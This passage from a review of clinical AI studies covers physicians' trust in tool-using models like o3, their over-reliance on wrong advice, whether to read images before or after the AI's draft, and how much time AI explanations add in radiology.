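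The physicians judged the reasoning that used tools more trustworthy in 84% of cases. When they ranked the three final answers by how willing they were to adopt them, they put o3 with tools first in 49% of cases, o3 without tools in 32% and GPT-4o in 19%.

In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat, and o3 without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. The version with tools began with the same plan, checked it against her history, looked up a guideline and switched to verapamil because adenosine can narrow the airways in people with asthma. A physician could open the guideline to confirm this reason, but it would not show whether the model had read the ECG correctly.

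These rankings record a stated preference, and no physician diagnosed or treated anyone. Yan and colleagues count a case as over-reliance when a physician ranks a wrong answer first. But the physician has to rank one answer first even if all three are wrong, so a first-place ranking doesn't necessarily mean the physician would have acted on that answer. They report that over-reliance persisted despite the visible tools.

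In studies that measured both, clinicians' opinions of an aid did not match how well they performed with it. Kayser and colleagues' participants liked text explanations best, and 78% ranked them first or second of the four conditions. They judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate by design. Yet when the model's suggestions were wrong, participants did worst with text alone. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, even though the differential diagnosis led them to follow far more wrong answers. A hospital could therefore easily choose the wrong product if it relied on which one its clinicians found most helpful.

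### Who reads first?

Clinicians can compare a model's output with an independent opinion if they read the image before seeing the output, but not if they read it afterwards. In the earlier example, a VLM's report of a pleural effusion raised the probability of one to 40%. If a clinician who has not seen that report reads the film as accurately as the ultrasound in that example, a positive reading raises the probability to 87%. If the clinician sees the report first and as a result agrees with 95% of true reports and 50% of false ones, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raises the probability to only 56%.

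Reading the image before the draft also helps clinicians catch omissions, because a reader who has already seen a pneumothorax will notice that the draft doesn't mention it.

Some evidence supports the opposite order. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic decision support, where suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped very little afterwards. They infer that explanations from language models may also work best early on. But if most advice is right, showing it early could raise average accuracy simply because physicians follow more of it. To settle the question for error detection, a trial would have to vary the order and report results separately for right and wrong advice.

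Advice can still help readers who have already recorded a diagnosis. In one of Song and colleagues' cases, a man with diabetes had a fungal infection of the lung, and three of five readers started with the wrong diagnosis. After they saw the model's correct suggestion and its rationale, all five chose the right one. A department that keeps both readings can also count how often readers changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after seeing the model's output, and how often they did the reverse.

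This order requires clinicians to read every image in full, which removes much of the time saving expected from draft reports. A department could reserve it for films where a missed finding would be dangerous, or for a random sample that it uses to monitor the others.

### The time it takes

Explanations slowed participants down in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a film with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Text added about 7 seconds (19%) per film, or about 11 minutes over 100 films. Participants spent no longer on wrong or badly explained suggestions than on the rest, so there is no sign that the mistakes prompted them to look again.

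There is little evidence on total working time. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with a confidence interval from about 4 minutes saved to 5 minutes lost. It also found that documentation quality improved when clinicians worked with a language model, but factual error rates remained high, at roughly 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results.

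None of the image experiments described here asked radiologists to edit a draft report. Planting errors, as the *NEJM AI* trial did, would help show whether drafts like Harrison.ai's save time partly because radiologists check less. Researchers could invent nodules, switch left and right, and omit fractures in some of the drafts, then count how many of these errors remain in the signed reports and how many correct sentences the radiologists delete.
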